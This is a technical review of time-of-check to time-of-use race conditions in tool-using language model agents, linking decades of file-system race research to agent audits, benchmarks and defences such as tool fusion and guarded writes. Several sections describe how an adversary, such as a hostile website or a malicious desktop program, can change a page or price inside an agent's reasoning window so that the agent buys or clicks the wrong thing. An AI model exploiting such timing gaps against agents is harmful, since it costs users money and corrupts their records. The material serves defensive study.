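# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in tool-using language model agents

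## What the gap is and how tool-using agents open it

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the time between when a program reads a fact and when an action that depends on that fact takes effect. If the fact changes in between, the action is based on information that is no longer true. Security engineers have known about this fault for decades, mostly from programs that inspect a file and then open it. It has reappeared in language model agents. In these programs, a large language model chooses actions such as editing files, updating records or clicking on web pages, and other software carries them out.

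Suppose a user tells such an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent loads the page, reads a price of $500, reasons for several seconds, and presses the buy button. During those seconds the price has risen, so the site charges $700. This example comes from DynWeb, a set of test pages that Jiang, Liu and colleagues built for *Atomicity for Agents* (2026). In DynWeb, the next page doesn't show the new price either, so the agent sees nothing there that would reveal the mistake.

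### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop: it observes, reasons, calls a tool, and observes again. The model at the centre only produces output. It "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*), so it cannot fetch a price or press a button. The developer therefore gives it a list of tools, each an operation with a name and a description of its inputs. A tool call is structured output in which the model names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary code receives the call, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

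OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code, then sends the output to the model in a second request. The model returns either a final reply or more tool calls. If it returns more calls, the cycle repeats.

Buying the ticket takes at least two tool calls. One returns the page showing the $500 price, and a later one presses the button. The model takes time to generate its reasoning between these calls, and the price can change meanwhile because nothing in the loop notifies the shop of the pending decision or locks the price.

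What the agent has read also stays in its context, the running record of instructions, tool calls and results that the model works from during a task. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe this record as append-only: each step adds to the end and leaves the rest unchanged, partly so that the system can reuse computation it has already done on the earlier part. As a result, an agent that once read the value v0 will treat v0 as current at every later step, even after the real value has become v1, until something triggers a new read or the surrounding software sends a message about the change. In Anthropic's description of the loop, every new request repeats the earlier messages, so the "$500" goes back to the model each time, with no indication of its age unless the developer adds one. A stale observation is something the agent read that is no longer true but remains in its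 context.

Training does little to prepare a model for this. Developers mostly train agents in environments that wait for the agent to act, as Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They trained a small model that way on the video games Frogger and Snake, then let the games keep running while it reasoned. At the highest speed, it lost at least 97% of its reward. This shows that skill learned in an environment that waits does not always carry over to one that keeps changing. It is only loose evidence about stale observations in particular, since a player can also lose by moving too late, and a shop's prices change more slowly than the traffic in Frogger.

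### Check, use and window

The check is the moment an agent reads or verifies a fact that a later action depends on. The use is the moment that action takes effect. The window is the time between them, when the fact can change.

The check on the ticket price happens when the browser tool captures the page, not when the model compares 500 with 600, because the comparison uses the captured copy. The use happens when the shop's server records the sale, shortly after the click. The window between them therefore includes the model's reasoning, the network delays and the tool's running time. If the system asks a person to approve the purchase, the window also includes the time that person takes to respond.

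The ticket purchase has a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. The agent takes the same steps either way, but the user pays $500 if the order reaches the server before the price rise and $700 if it arrives after.

Programmers have two classic ways to close the gap. They can make the check and the use atomic, meaning that the system carries them out as one step and nothing else can change the state partway through. A shop would offer such a step if it accepted the order "one ticket, at no more than $600" and compared the price itself while recording the sale. Programmers can also use a lock, a hold on a resource that makes other writers wait until it is released. In this example, the shop would freeze the price until the agent had finished.

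Agents often have neither an atomic check-and-act step nor a lock. Jiang and colleagues trace the problem in browsers to the missing atomic step. A browser handles an agent's clicks and keystrokes like any others, and it has no standard way for an outside program to pause a page while the program decides what to do. Databases and file systems have locks, but their designers assumed they would be held briefly. Lyu and colleagues note that a lock which a database transaction holds for milliseconds would last for minutes if an agent held it while reasoning, and everyone else who needed the same object would have to wait.

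### How long the window lasts

The window comes in two sizes, depending on whether the check and the use belong to the same step.

The gap can open within a single step, when the screen changes after the agent looks at it but before its click lands. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between capturing the screenshot and dispatching the mouse or keyboard event on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Jiang and colleagues report that a single reasoning step in a browser agent usually takes 5 to 15 seconds. Xu's sample is small, with ten tasks on one machine. A faster model would shorten the interval, but it would have to be about a thousand times faster to reach the scale of a database transaction.

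*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) places the gap between a tool call in which the agent reads something and a later call that relies on it. In its tests of GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workspace, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between successive calls where the second depended on the first. That is close to the shortest such a window can be, because in a long task many other calls may come between the read and the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of the upper end. It reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn before it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. If the agent read a file at the start of such a turn and overwrote it at the end, the window was as long as the turn, and it was longer still if the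 agent had read the file in an earlier turn.

The longer the window between check and use, the more likely a change is, even when nobody means harm. If a price changes at random moments, on average λ times per second, the chance of at least one change in a window of w seconds is 1 − e^(−λw). For a price that changes once an hour on average, a program with a 5-millisecond window encounters a change in about one in 720,000 purchases. For an agent with Xu's average window of 6.51 seconds, it is about one in 550. With a 45-minute window, the chance is 53%. Real prices move in bursts, so these figures are only a guide to scale. Still, a flaw that could go years without causing trouble in an ordinary program can cause it weekly when an agent does the same job.

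The two kinds of gap also need different fixes. Within a single step, the tool that performs the click can compare the current screen with the one the model saw. Across many calls, the software must first identify which earlier read the action depends on, and a tool call does not normally include that information. Research on these gaps in agents is recent and has treated the two kinds separately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists only two papers under this problem: Lilienthal and Hong's study of successive calls and a later study of browser agents.

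### When a change makes the action wrong

Jiang and colleagues state the fault as a formal condition. Write s_c for the state of the page at the check and s_u for its state at the use. Let a be the action the agent has chosen, and let Bind(a, s) be the concrete element or value that a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

`s_c ≠ s_u  and  Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)`

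The condition holds when the page has changed and the same action now refers to something else. In the ticket example, a is "press the buy button", which means a purchase at $500 in s_c and at $700 in s_u, so both halves of the condition hold. The definition includes values as well as elements because of cases like this one, where the button stays in place and only the price changes.

The second half of the condition is needed because web pages change all the time, and a new advertisement in the margin makes s_u differ from s_c without changing what the button does. But the condition still doesn't account for the user's purpose. If the price rises from $500 to $520, the value the action refers to changes, even though the purchase is still exactly what the user asked for.

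Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, supply the missing test. They write down the conditions that make an action safe and ask whether these still hold after the change. A harmful change is one in the window that makes the pending action wrong or unsafe; after a harmless change the action is still right. The ticket gives an example of each combination:

| Change during the window | Has the page changed? | Does the action refer to something else? | Is the price still at most $600? | Result |
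|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new advertisement appears in the margin | Yes | No | Yes | Harmless |
| The price rises to $520 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmless |
| The price rises to $700 | Yes | Yes | No | Harmful |

Expiry doesn't fit the formal condition well. An expired login code still has the same digits, and the agent still types it into the same field, so it is hard to say that the action refers to anything new. Jiang and colleagues still count expired codes among their cases. A list of safety conditions covers them, since "the code is still valid" is one item on it. Anyone judging whether an agent is protected does better to start with that list and ask what verifies each item at the moment of use.

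### Where the changes come from

An adversary may change the fact on purpose. In Jiang and colleagues' threat model, the adversary runs a website that the agent visits but has no access to the agent, its model or its instructions. Xu considers a malicious program running on the same desktop with an ordinary user's rights.

More often, the change comes from people and programs authorized to make it. For example, a colleague may type into the spreadsheet cell that the agent is about to fill, or another agent may repair the configuration that this one has just read. A news site may also load its own advertisement late. Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement on the Forbes home page that appears shortly after the article and partly covers the place where a reader would click to continue.

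The passage of time alone can make a check out of date. One-time passwords expire, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, time out. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), which tests agents in games that do not pause, describes the more general problem that hazards emerge and other agents act while an agent is still reasoning.

Slow reporting produces the same symptoms. Zheng and colleagues mention database replicas, which are copies that serve reads and can lag behind the original, so a value can already be out of date when the agent first sees it. They also mention replies that time out after a write has gone through. The agent then misses a change it made itself, and if it tries again it may do the job twice.

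A guard at the point of use doesn't need to make these distinctions. A shop that compares the price with the limit while recording the sale will refuse the $700 purchase whoever raised the price. The source matters more for measures that only shorten the window. Halving a short window roughly halves the number of accidental collisions, but an adversary can time a change to fall within the window that remains. If the code has expired, checking it again only confirms that. The agent needs a new code and has to use it in time, and Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent that simply retries can fail in the same way repeatedly.

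### How the problem differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is the better-known danger for agents. An attacker deceives the model by planting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the model follows that text as though the user had written it.

A change between the check and the action can cause an error even when nothing has deceived the model. The model that bought the ticket read the true price, applied the user's rule correctly and chose the right button. Xu found the same problem on the desktop, where the model looked at a genuine checkout form and gave the correct position for its order button, but the click landed on something else. The change doesn't have to come from an attacker, either. Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents working on the same live server cluster. Each agent reasoned soundly and reported success, but together they left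 the cluster in a state that they could not have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

Researchers therefore treat timing gaps and prompt injection as separate problems. Lilienthal and Hong removed the prompt injection tasks from the collection they used to build their tests, and Jiang and colleagues exclude injection from their threat model. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists seven classes of risk, with indirect prompt injection in its own class and timing gaps in another, alongside fake buttons and misleading overlays. That grouping obscures a useful distinction, because a fake button misleads the model when it looks at the page, whereas in a timing gap the model may have seen the page accurately.

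This difference determines which defences can work. A filter for hidden instructions does not flag "$500". A more capable model reasons better, but still from an outdated price. Even a reviewer who later reads the agent's full record sees a correct reading, a correct comparison and an authorised purchase, because the $700 appears nowhere in the agent's context. To find the fault, the reviewer needs the shop's record of the price at the time of sale.

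## What file-system races taught about closing the gap

Programmers learned from file-system races how hard this gap is to close. Unix looks up a file name each time a program uses it, and the name may lead to a different file each time. A program that checks a file by name and then opens it by the same name can therefore check one file and open another. Researchers have been trying to fix this flaw since the 1990s, and one of their best-argued defences failed within a year.

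### One name, two lookups

Some Unix programs run with more rights than the person who starts them. On many systems, one of these was the terminal program xterm, which could save a log of the session to a file that the user named. It was supposed to write only where the user could, so it first called access, which has been in Unix since 1979 and checks whether the person who started the program may use the file with a given name. If so, xterm called open with the same name. But open used xterm's own rights, so it would succeed on almost any file.

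Each of the two calls is atomic, but the pair is not. If the name comes to refer to a protected file after `access` returns, the program opens that file for someone who has no right to it. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, call this a binding flaw, because the programmer wrongly assumes that the name stays bound to one object. This flaw fits the formal condition that Jiang and colleagues later wrote for web pages, in which the same action refers to something else when it is used.

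Bishop and Dilger split the flaw into two conditions. The programming condition holds when the code leaves an interval between a check and an action that relies on it. The environmental condition holds when someone untrusted can change the checked fact during that interval. An attacker needs both, so the same code can be safe in a directory that only the administrator can alter and unsafe in the shared temporary directory. To test the environment, an analyst checks each component of the path, since anyone who can redirect one directory can redirect the whole name. If the program reads the file rather than overwriting it, the contents need protection too.

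The programming condition is visible in source code, so Bishop and Dilger wrote a scanner for it. The scanner looked for pairs of file calls whose file name arguments were written identically. In version 8.6.10 of the mail server sendmail, it reported 24 suspicious pairs, and manual analysis confirmed 5. In many of the other pairs, the two calls could never run one after the other. The scanner could also miss real flaws, for example when a program kept the same file name in two variables.

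Bishop and Dilger show that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this kind, though a better scanner would make fewer mistakes. They also point to a more practical obstacle, which is that whether a call counts as a check depends on the programmer's purpose. A program might read a file's attributes just to display them, or to decide whether to proceed.

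### Repeating the check

Finding the flaw still left programmers with the job of fixing it, and many hoped to do so with the calls they already had. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no fixed sequence of those calls would work, under three assumptions:

- The program can learn what the user is allowed to open only by asking about the name.
- No call both checks permission and returns a fixed reference to the file.
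- The attacker can win every race, meaning that the attacker can always make a change between two of the program's calls.

In the proof, `a` stands for a call that checks permission and `o` for any other call, so a proposed defence becomes a string such as `aoao`. If the name leads to a permitted file at every `a` and to the same forbidden file at every `o`, every check passes and all the other calls reach the same file. The program then has no inconsistency to detect, however many checks it makes. Dean and Hu note that the argument extends beyond files to any case where a program cannot check and acquire something in a single step.

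They then challenged the assumption about timing, which seemed too generous to the attacker. On single-processor machines, they found that an attacker won the plain race between access and open once in 1.5 million attempts on Linux and 14 times in a million on FreeBSD. On an old 40 MHz Sun, the attacker won 1,316 times in a million. The attacker won far more often on a machine with two processors, 117,573 times in a million, because the attacker's program could run at the same time as its target.

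Their defence repeats the two calls k more times and confirms after each round that the name still opens the same file. An attacker now has to win 2k + 1 races in a row. If each is an independent event with probability p, the chance of winning them all is about

`p^(2k+1)`

With p at one in ten and k at 7, the formula gives 10^−15, so Dean and Hu recommended k = 7. They also tested the formula on a program slowed with pauses so that an attacker could easily win each race. With pauses of random length, successful attacks fell from 99,992 in 100,000 at k = 0 to 550 at k = 5. With predictable pauses, attacks succeeded almost every time, even at moderately large k. The protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing when each call would happen.

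Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) showed that the attacker need not guess the timing, in a reply that shares its main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, with the original paper. Their attack slowed each file lookup and detected when it had begun, so the attacker could react to it. Against the recommended k = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. With k = 1,000 on Linux, it still succeeded in 83 of 100. If the races were independent, the attacker's chance of winning each one would have to be more than 99.99%, so adding more races would give little protection. Borisov and colleagues also built a stronger version of the defense that made its calls in random order, and at k = 100 they beat it in 19% to 88% of trials, depending on the system.

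*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, published in 2008 by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, quotes a note on Hu's web page accepting that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. The attack had worked because the attacker supplied the path and could make it very slow to look up. Tsafrir and colleagues kept the repeated checks but had the program walk the path itself, one component at a time, and run the checks on each short step.

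Tsafrir and colleagues tested the method against a hypothetical attacker who knew at every instant what the defending program was doing. They calculated that on the most vulnerable machine with a local disk, the attacker would need on average a little over a month to succeed at k = 7, and 53 years at k = 9. Over a network file system, the worst case at k = 9 was about ten months. They said that these tests were not proof, and that the method depended on attackers being unable to consistently slow down the lookup of a single component.

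That assumption failed as well. *Defense and Attack Techniques Against File-Based TOCTOU Vulnerabilities*, a systematic review by Raducu, Rodríguez and Álvarez (2022), describes a later attack by Cai and colleagues that defeated both schemes by slowing the operating system's name lookup. Each defence was a series of what this report calls rechecks, second reads made as separate steps from the action. Each worked only while the attacker could not control the timing, and its designers had underestimated how much control an attacker could have.

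### The remedies that lasted

The more durable remedies break one of the other two assumptions or prevent untrusted users from changing the name at all, rather than trying to lower the attacker's odds of winning the race.

**Stable references.** When a Unix program opens a file, the system returns a file descriptor, a number that stays attached to that file even if the name later leads elsewhere. Bishop and Dilger derive the rule that two calls using the same descriptor always act on the same file, whereas two calls using the same name may not. One of the flaws they found in sendmail let a user change the permissions on someone else's file, and version 8.7 fixed it by making the change through a descriptor.

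A descriptor protects a program only once the program has obtained it. A program that checks the name first and opens the file afterwards still has the original gap. Tsafrir and colleagues list Windows among the vulnerable systems, while the review by Raducu and colleagues describes it as free of these file races because it manages files through similar references, called handles. It is safer to design as if Windows is vulnerable, since a program can check a name before it obtains a handle.

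A descriptor also fixes only which file the program is using, so another program may still change the contents. It doesn't settle permission either. Tsafrir and colleagues point out that a file may be marked readable by everyone and still sit inside a private directory, so permission depends on every directory in the path. They outline a way to check this without relying on timing, in which the program opens each component of the path in turn and reads the owner and permissions from the object it has just opened.

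The system must also never reassign the reference. Many defences recognise a file by its inode number, the file system's internal index for it. Raducu and colleagues deleted files on several file systems and found that some gave the old number to a new file, so a matching number there doesn't guarantee that the file is the same.

**The check and the use can be a single operation.** A program can skip the separate permission check and have the operating system check permission as it opens the file. The *Race Conditions* chapter of FreeBSD's developer handbook recommends that privileged programs take on the user's identity and then call open directly. The call fails if the user has no right to the file. Similarly, a program can request a new file on the condition that no file of that name exists, and the system tests the condition as it creates the file. Version guards and condition guards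 apply the same idea to database records.

Dropping and regaining rights works differently across versions of Unix, so some programmers prefer a helper process that gives up its extra rights for good, opens the file and passes back the descriptor. Borisov and colleagues measured what this costs, in microseconds per file:

| Method | Linux | FreeBSD | Solaris | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| access, then open | 3 | 8 | 253 | Unsafe |
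| Dean and Hu's repeated checks, k = 7 | 30 | 91 | 2,210 | Defeated |
| Dean and Hu's repeated checks, k = 100 | 393 | 1,190 | 27,600 | Defeated |
| Helper process with only the user's rights | 135 | 582 | 5,750 | Safe |

The three machines differ in speed, so only comparisons within a column mean much. The helper took 23 to 73 times as long as the unsafe pair, which explains why Dean and Hu looked for something faster. Borisov and colleagues consider the helper portable and ran it on all three systems. Tsafrir and colleagues disagree, because systems also differ in how one process passes a descriptor to another. Dean and Hu had suggested a cleaner solution, an option to make `open` itself apply the user's rights, but that required changing the operating system.

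Limiting how names resolve can prevent some of these races. Many of them rely on symbolic links, which redirect a lookup to another path. Linux and FreeBSD let a program refuse to open a file if its name is a symbolic link, but Tsafrir and colleagues warn that this covers only the last component of the path, so an earlier directory may still be a link. A program that walks the path itself can reject links at every level. An administrator can also keep sensitive files out of directories that other users can alter, which removes the environmental condition for the race without changing the code.

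In **atomic replacement**, a program writes the new version of a file under a temporary name and then renames it over the old one. Other programs see either the complete old file or the complete new one, but the rename doesn't check that the new version is still right. If someone else edited the original after the program read it, the rename silently discards that edit. The rename also depends on the directory's name still referring to the same directory. Bishop and Dilger describe a password-changing program that finished with a rename and was still vulnerable because it looked up the directory by name at several steps.

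### How common the weakness remains

Programmers have to apply these remedies themselves, and much of the research has focused on protecting programs that lack them. Raducu and colleagues found 41 papers on file races up to 2021, 37 on defence and 4 on attack. They grouped the defences into 35 solutions, 21 that work inside the operating system's kernel and 14 that work outside it. Some search source code or execution logs for races. Others watch a program as it runs and block or suspend whatever interferes with it, or run it on a private copy of the files until the user accepts the changes. TxOS, an experimental version of Linux, lets programmers group several system calls into one transaction.

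No operating system had officially adopted any of these defences as a general solution, and Raducu and colleagues think a universal solution is unlikely. Many of the defences handle only particular cases, slow the system down or assume too much about the file system. A monitor that intercepts calls can also create a new gap between when it inspects a call and when the system executes it. Almost three-quarters of the work could not be reproduced, mostly because the code was missing, so outsiders have had little chance to test the results.

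The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws that the non-profit MITRE maintains, lists this weakness as *CWE-367*. The entry covers races between check and use in general, whether or not a file is involved. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 1,408 records under that number, and CIRCL's page of the same title listed 1,216, so the total is best taken as somewhere above a thousand known cases. The newest record in GCVE's list, from July 2026, concerned a login component rather than files. The component looked up a single-use authorization code and then deleted it as a separate step, so two simultaneous requests could both redeem it.

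This weakness is uncommon compared with others. MITRE ranks weaknesses by how frequent and severe they are, and its latest ranking draws on 39,080 vulnerability records, according to *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE's *2025 On the Cusp* (2025), which covers places 26 to 40, lists the broader category of race conditions 36th. None of the records in that category appeared in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. These counts include only flaws that somebody found and reported, and a fault that depends on timing is easy to miss in testing.

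MITRE's most basic advice for CWE-367, which GCVE reproduces, is not to check before the use. This doesn't fix the underlying problem, but it avoids the "false sense of security" that a separate check gives.

### What carries over to agents

Dean and Hu's proof applies to an agent whenever one tool reads a fact, another tool acts on it, and no tool does both. If an adversary controls the timing, reading the fact again cannot make the action safe. Their defence repeats the use as well as the check, which is harmless when a program opens a file eight times. It would not help an agent much, because an agent can't, for example, buy a ticket eight times to confirm the price.

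Further reads do help against accidental changes. The price in the previous section changes once an hour on average, so a 45-minute window meant a 53% chance of a change. If ordinary code rereads the price a tenth of a second before the purchase and stops when it is too high, the chance that the price changes between that reading and the purchase is about one in 36,000. Code has to make the comparison, because having the model read the new price and think about it would lengthen the window to several seconds.

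Stable references can help agents too, though agents often lack them. A typical file tool takes a path, opens the file, reads it and closes it within one call. By the time the model sees the text, the descriptor is gone and the agent has only the name. The next call looks that name up again, as xterm did. A tool developer can avoid this by returning an identifier that the system never reuses and requiring it in later calls. "Order 48213" is a better reference than "the order at the top of the list" because it always refers to the same order, although the contents of that order can still change between calls.

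Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition is also still useful for asking who can change the facts an agent relies on. Their method of searching for the programming condition is harder to apply to agents. A scanner can look for pairs of calls in sendmail because the programmer wrote them down in advance. Even with complete source code, 19 of the scanner's 24 reports were false. An agent chooses its calls while it works, and the check may be a line it read forty steps earlier for some other purpose.

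File-system researchers also worked with a small, documented set of calls. Raducu and colleagues credit Wei and Pu with listing every pair of calls that can produce this flaw, with 224 pairs on Linux and 285 in the wider Unix standard. Nobody can write such a list for agents in general, because each developer gives them different tools. A tool's description may omit whether the tool reads live data or a cached copy, or whether it can refuse an action when the data has changed.

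The largest difference is the length of the window. On Borisov and colleagues' Linux machine, access and open together took 3 microseconds, and an attacker had to find a way to stretch that interval. In Xu's desktop agent, the window averaged 6.51 seconds, about two million times as long. Anyone who can change what the agent relies on has that long to act without slowing anything down, so a defence for agents should assume that the attacker wins the race.

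The same slowness makes the safe remedies practical. A helper process that added 132 microseconds to every file noticeably slowed a program that opened thousands of them. That delay would be negligible for an agent that spends seconds on each decision, and even a check at the point of use that took a thousand times as long would be acceptable.

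## Finding the places where an agent checks first and acts later

An agent's calls aren't fixed in advance, so anyone looking for gaps has to start from a task and the calls the agent makes to complete it. Lilienthal and Hong published a procedure for finding gaps this way in August 2025, along with a set of test tasks and three defences.

### Auditing one task by hand

The auditor needs the user's request and the tool calls in order, and then takes three steps:

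1. Mark each call that reads the state of something, such as an inbox or a calendar.
2. Mark each later call that assumes this state still holds.
3. Ask whether a change between the two calls could make the assumption false.

If the answer is yes for any pair, the task is vulnerable.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book an hour with Dana on Thursday afternoon, at a time when the user is free, and to email Dana the time. The agent lists Thursday's events, looks up Dana's address, creates an event from 14:00 to 15:00, and sends the email. Those four calls contain four pairs to examine:

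| Earlier call | Later call | Assumption | Change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| List events | Create event | 14:00 to 15:00 is free | A colleague books 14:30 |
| Look up address | Create event | The address is still Dana's | Dana gets a new address |
| Look up address | Send email | The address is still Dana's | Dana gets a new address |
| Create event | Send email | The meeting is still at 14:00 | Someone moves it to 16:00 |

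A new meeting at 10:00 would also change the calendar, but the booking would still be correct. The last pair is easy to overlook because its first call, which creates the event, is a write. That call also sets the time that the email repeats.

The procedure gives only a yes or no for each task, but someone protecting an agent also needs to know which check-and-act pair to fix first. That depends partly on who can change the fact the agent checked, which is Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition. Many colleagues may be able to put a meeting in the 14:00 slot, and if the calendar accepts overlapping events, the agent will double-book the user and report success. Dana's address rarely changes, so a pair that relies on it is probably less urgent.

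The procedure only finds gaps between separate tool calls, so it misses the case that Jiang and colleagues study, in which a page changes within a single browser step. It also starts from what the agent reads during the task, so if the agent relies on a note it saved last week or something the user said an hour ago, the auditor should add that to the list as an earlier read.

### What TOCTOU-Bench counted

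Lilienthal and Hong applied the procedure to AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, each with a reference sequence of correct tool calls. They started with 97 tasks and removed those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two calls. The remaining 66 make up TOCTOU-Bench. They labelled these by hand and marked 56 (85%) as vulnerable.

That percentage measures how often office work involves checking something and then acting on it, not how often the work goes wrong. A task counts as vulnerable if a change could invalidate an assumption, however unlikely the change. Nobody altered a calendar or an inbox while an agent was running, so the benchmark doesn't show how often attacks would succeed or accidental changes would cause failures. The labels also depend on judgement, and Lilienthal and Hong don't report whether a second person would have assigned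 the same ones.

They ran the agent on only one model, GPT-4o, which is now old. When it planned the 66 tasks itself, they judged 55 of its plans vulnerable, almost the same number as for the reference sequences. This suggests that the vulnerable structure comes mostly from the tasks and tools. A newer model with the same tools would still have to read the calendar before booking a free slot.

### Labelling pairs of tools automatically

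Nobody can label every plan of a working agent by hand, so Lilienthal and Hong built a detector called State Integrity Monitoring. Before any task begins, it asks GPT-4o to judge every ordered pair of tools in an environment from their descriptions, and to mark a pair as potentially vulnerable if the first tool reads a resource and the second modifies the same resource or an overlapping one. An environment with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools.

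The marked pairs then become a finite automaton, a machine that changes state as calls arrive. When the agent lists calendar events, the automaton moves to a state that records this. If the agent later proposes to create an event, the automaton reaches a forbidden state, and the system halts the call and alerts the user.

The detector caught 25% of the vulnerable cases on the reference sequences, or 14 of 56. On the agent's own plans it caught 14%, about 8. Lilienthal and Hong also report the area under the curve (AUC), a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of vulnerable from safe cases. The detector scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's plans. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

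`AUC = (share of vulnerable cases caught + 1 − share of safe cases flagged) / 2`

Under the formula, a detector that catches 25% with no false alarms scores 0.625, and one that catches 14% scores 0.57. The reported scores therefore imply that the detector flagged almost no safe tasks, though the benchmark has only ten of them. A flag from such a detector is worth investigating, but treating every unflagged reference sequence as safe would have meant missing 42 vulnerable ones.

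### Why tool descriptions are not enough

Lilienthal and Hong attribute the low detection rate to the detector's limited context. GPT-4o saw only descriptions of two tools, whereas a person labelling a task sees the request and the plan.

In the example of the meeting with Dana, the labelling rule, taken literally, covers only the first of the four pairs in the table. It misses the other three because looking up an address and sending an email involve different resources, and creating the event is a write. The rule can also flag too much. If the user had asked for 14:00 regardless of what else was in the calendar, creating the event would not depend on listing the events first, but the rule would still flag the pair because the tools are the same.

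One of Lilienthal and Hong's published logs contains a similar miss. The user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads the messages in four of them, and replies in the right one. The system flags listing the channels and then sending a message as a pair. But the agent chose the channel based on the messages it had read, and the log contains no flag for reading those messages and then sending the reply.

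*ParaAgent* (2026) did similar labelling on a much larger scale to find out which calls can run in parallel. Several language models judged pairs from a library of 50,011 tools and found 147,503 dependencies. They classed 71% of these as soft, meaning that the order isn't mandatory and may vary with the task and the values that actually pass between the tools. So here too, for most of these pairs, a label on the tools alone isn't enough to tell whether one call depends on the other.

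Descriptions can also be missing or wrong. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. These marks are optional and unenforced, and none of them identifies the record a tool reads or the facts a later write depends on. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had none of these marks. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of all the tools and marked every one. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents a detector for tools whose descriptions don't match their code and sorts the mismatches into seven types.

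Better information can come from the software itself. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program's source code and builds a graph of its parts and the dependencies between them. It recovered a median of 28 links per project, compared with 2 and 0 for two earlier tools, which don't model how data flows through an agent. *Contract2Tool* (2026) aims to learn from observed evidence what each tool requires and what it changes, because developers seldom write this down. An auditor can use either to draft the list of pairs, but the draft may be incomplete because, as Zheng and colleagues note, conditions that a language model infers are known to be partial.

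### Rewriting the request

Lilienthal and Hong's second defence changes the user's request before the agent plans. A language model receives the request and the list of tools, and rewrites any wording that could lead the agent to check something and then act in a separate step. For example, a request to see whether a database record is available and then update it becomes a request to update the record only if it still exists and is valid at that moment.

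This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the original requests were so explicit that they left the agent few other ways to plan, and expect more benefit on open-ended tasks.

The rewritten request describes an atomic step, but an agent can't perform one if it has separate tools for reading and updating the record. It can only recheck the record just before writing, which shortens the window but doesn't close it.

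Agents also don't reliably act on such reminders. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an incorrect stored record and told them to inspect the current workspace and refresh whatever was relevant. The agents refreshed something in 105 of 150 cases but finished only 42% of the tasks correctly and safely. A system that identified and verified the records behind the proposed action finished 89%. The errors in this test came from stored memory, not from a change seconds earlier, but in both situations the agent has to work out which fact to recheck.

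### Fusing two tools into one

The third defence replaces a flagged pair of tools with a single tool that does both jobs. When the tools are separate, the model has to read the first result and generate the next call, which takes up most of the time between the check and the use. In the Slack environment, fusing the tools cut that time from an average of 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

The fused call that Lilienthal and Hong describe as atomic is atomic only from the agent's side. If the fused tool sends a read to the calendar service and then a write, a colleague's booking can still arrive between them. The call prevents this only if the service itself does, for example by checking that the slot is free as it creates the event. Otherwise fusion only shortens the window, by a factor of about 24.

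The logs show a more basic problem. In the coffee mug task, the agent had already chosen the channel and written its message when the system swapped in the fused tool, which listed the channels again and then sent the same message. Neither the paper's description nor its logs show any comparison between the new list and the old one. Without a comparison, the second read gives no protection, because the agent's decision still rests on the first read, which by then was about two seconds old. The 0.07 seconds is only the gap between the two halves of the fused call. The window that matters runs from the first read to the sending of the message, and it is as long as before.

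A fused booking tool would have the same flaw if it listed Thursday's events and then created the 14:00 event whatever it found. It has to receive the condition as well as the action, so that ordinary code can refuse the booking if another event now overlaps it. Whether a fused tool closes the gap depends on what it compares and whether the service prevents other writes between the comparison and the action.

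### The fall from 12% to 8%

Lilienthal and Hong also combined the three defences and ran all 66 tasks. Their headline result is that the share of executed trajectories containing vulnerabilities fell from 12% to 8%. (A trajectory is the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task.)

This figure is hard to reconcile with their other counts. They judged by hand that 55 of the agent's 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable before rewriting and 53 (80%) after. If the combined test had counted the same thing, it should have started near 83%. They don't explain why it started at 12% or say what total the percentages are based on.

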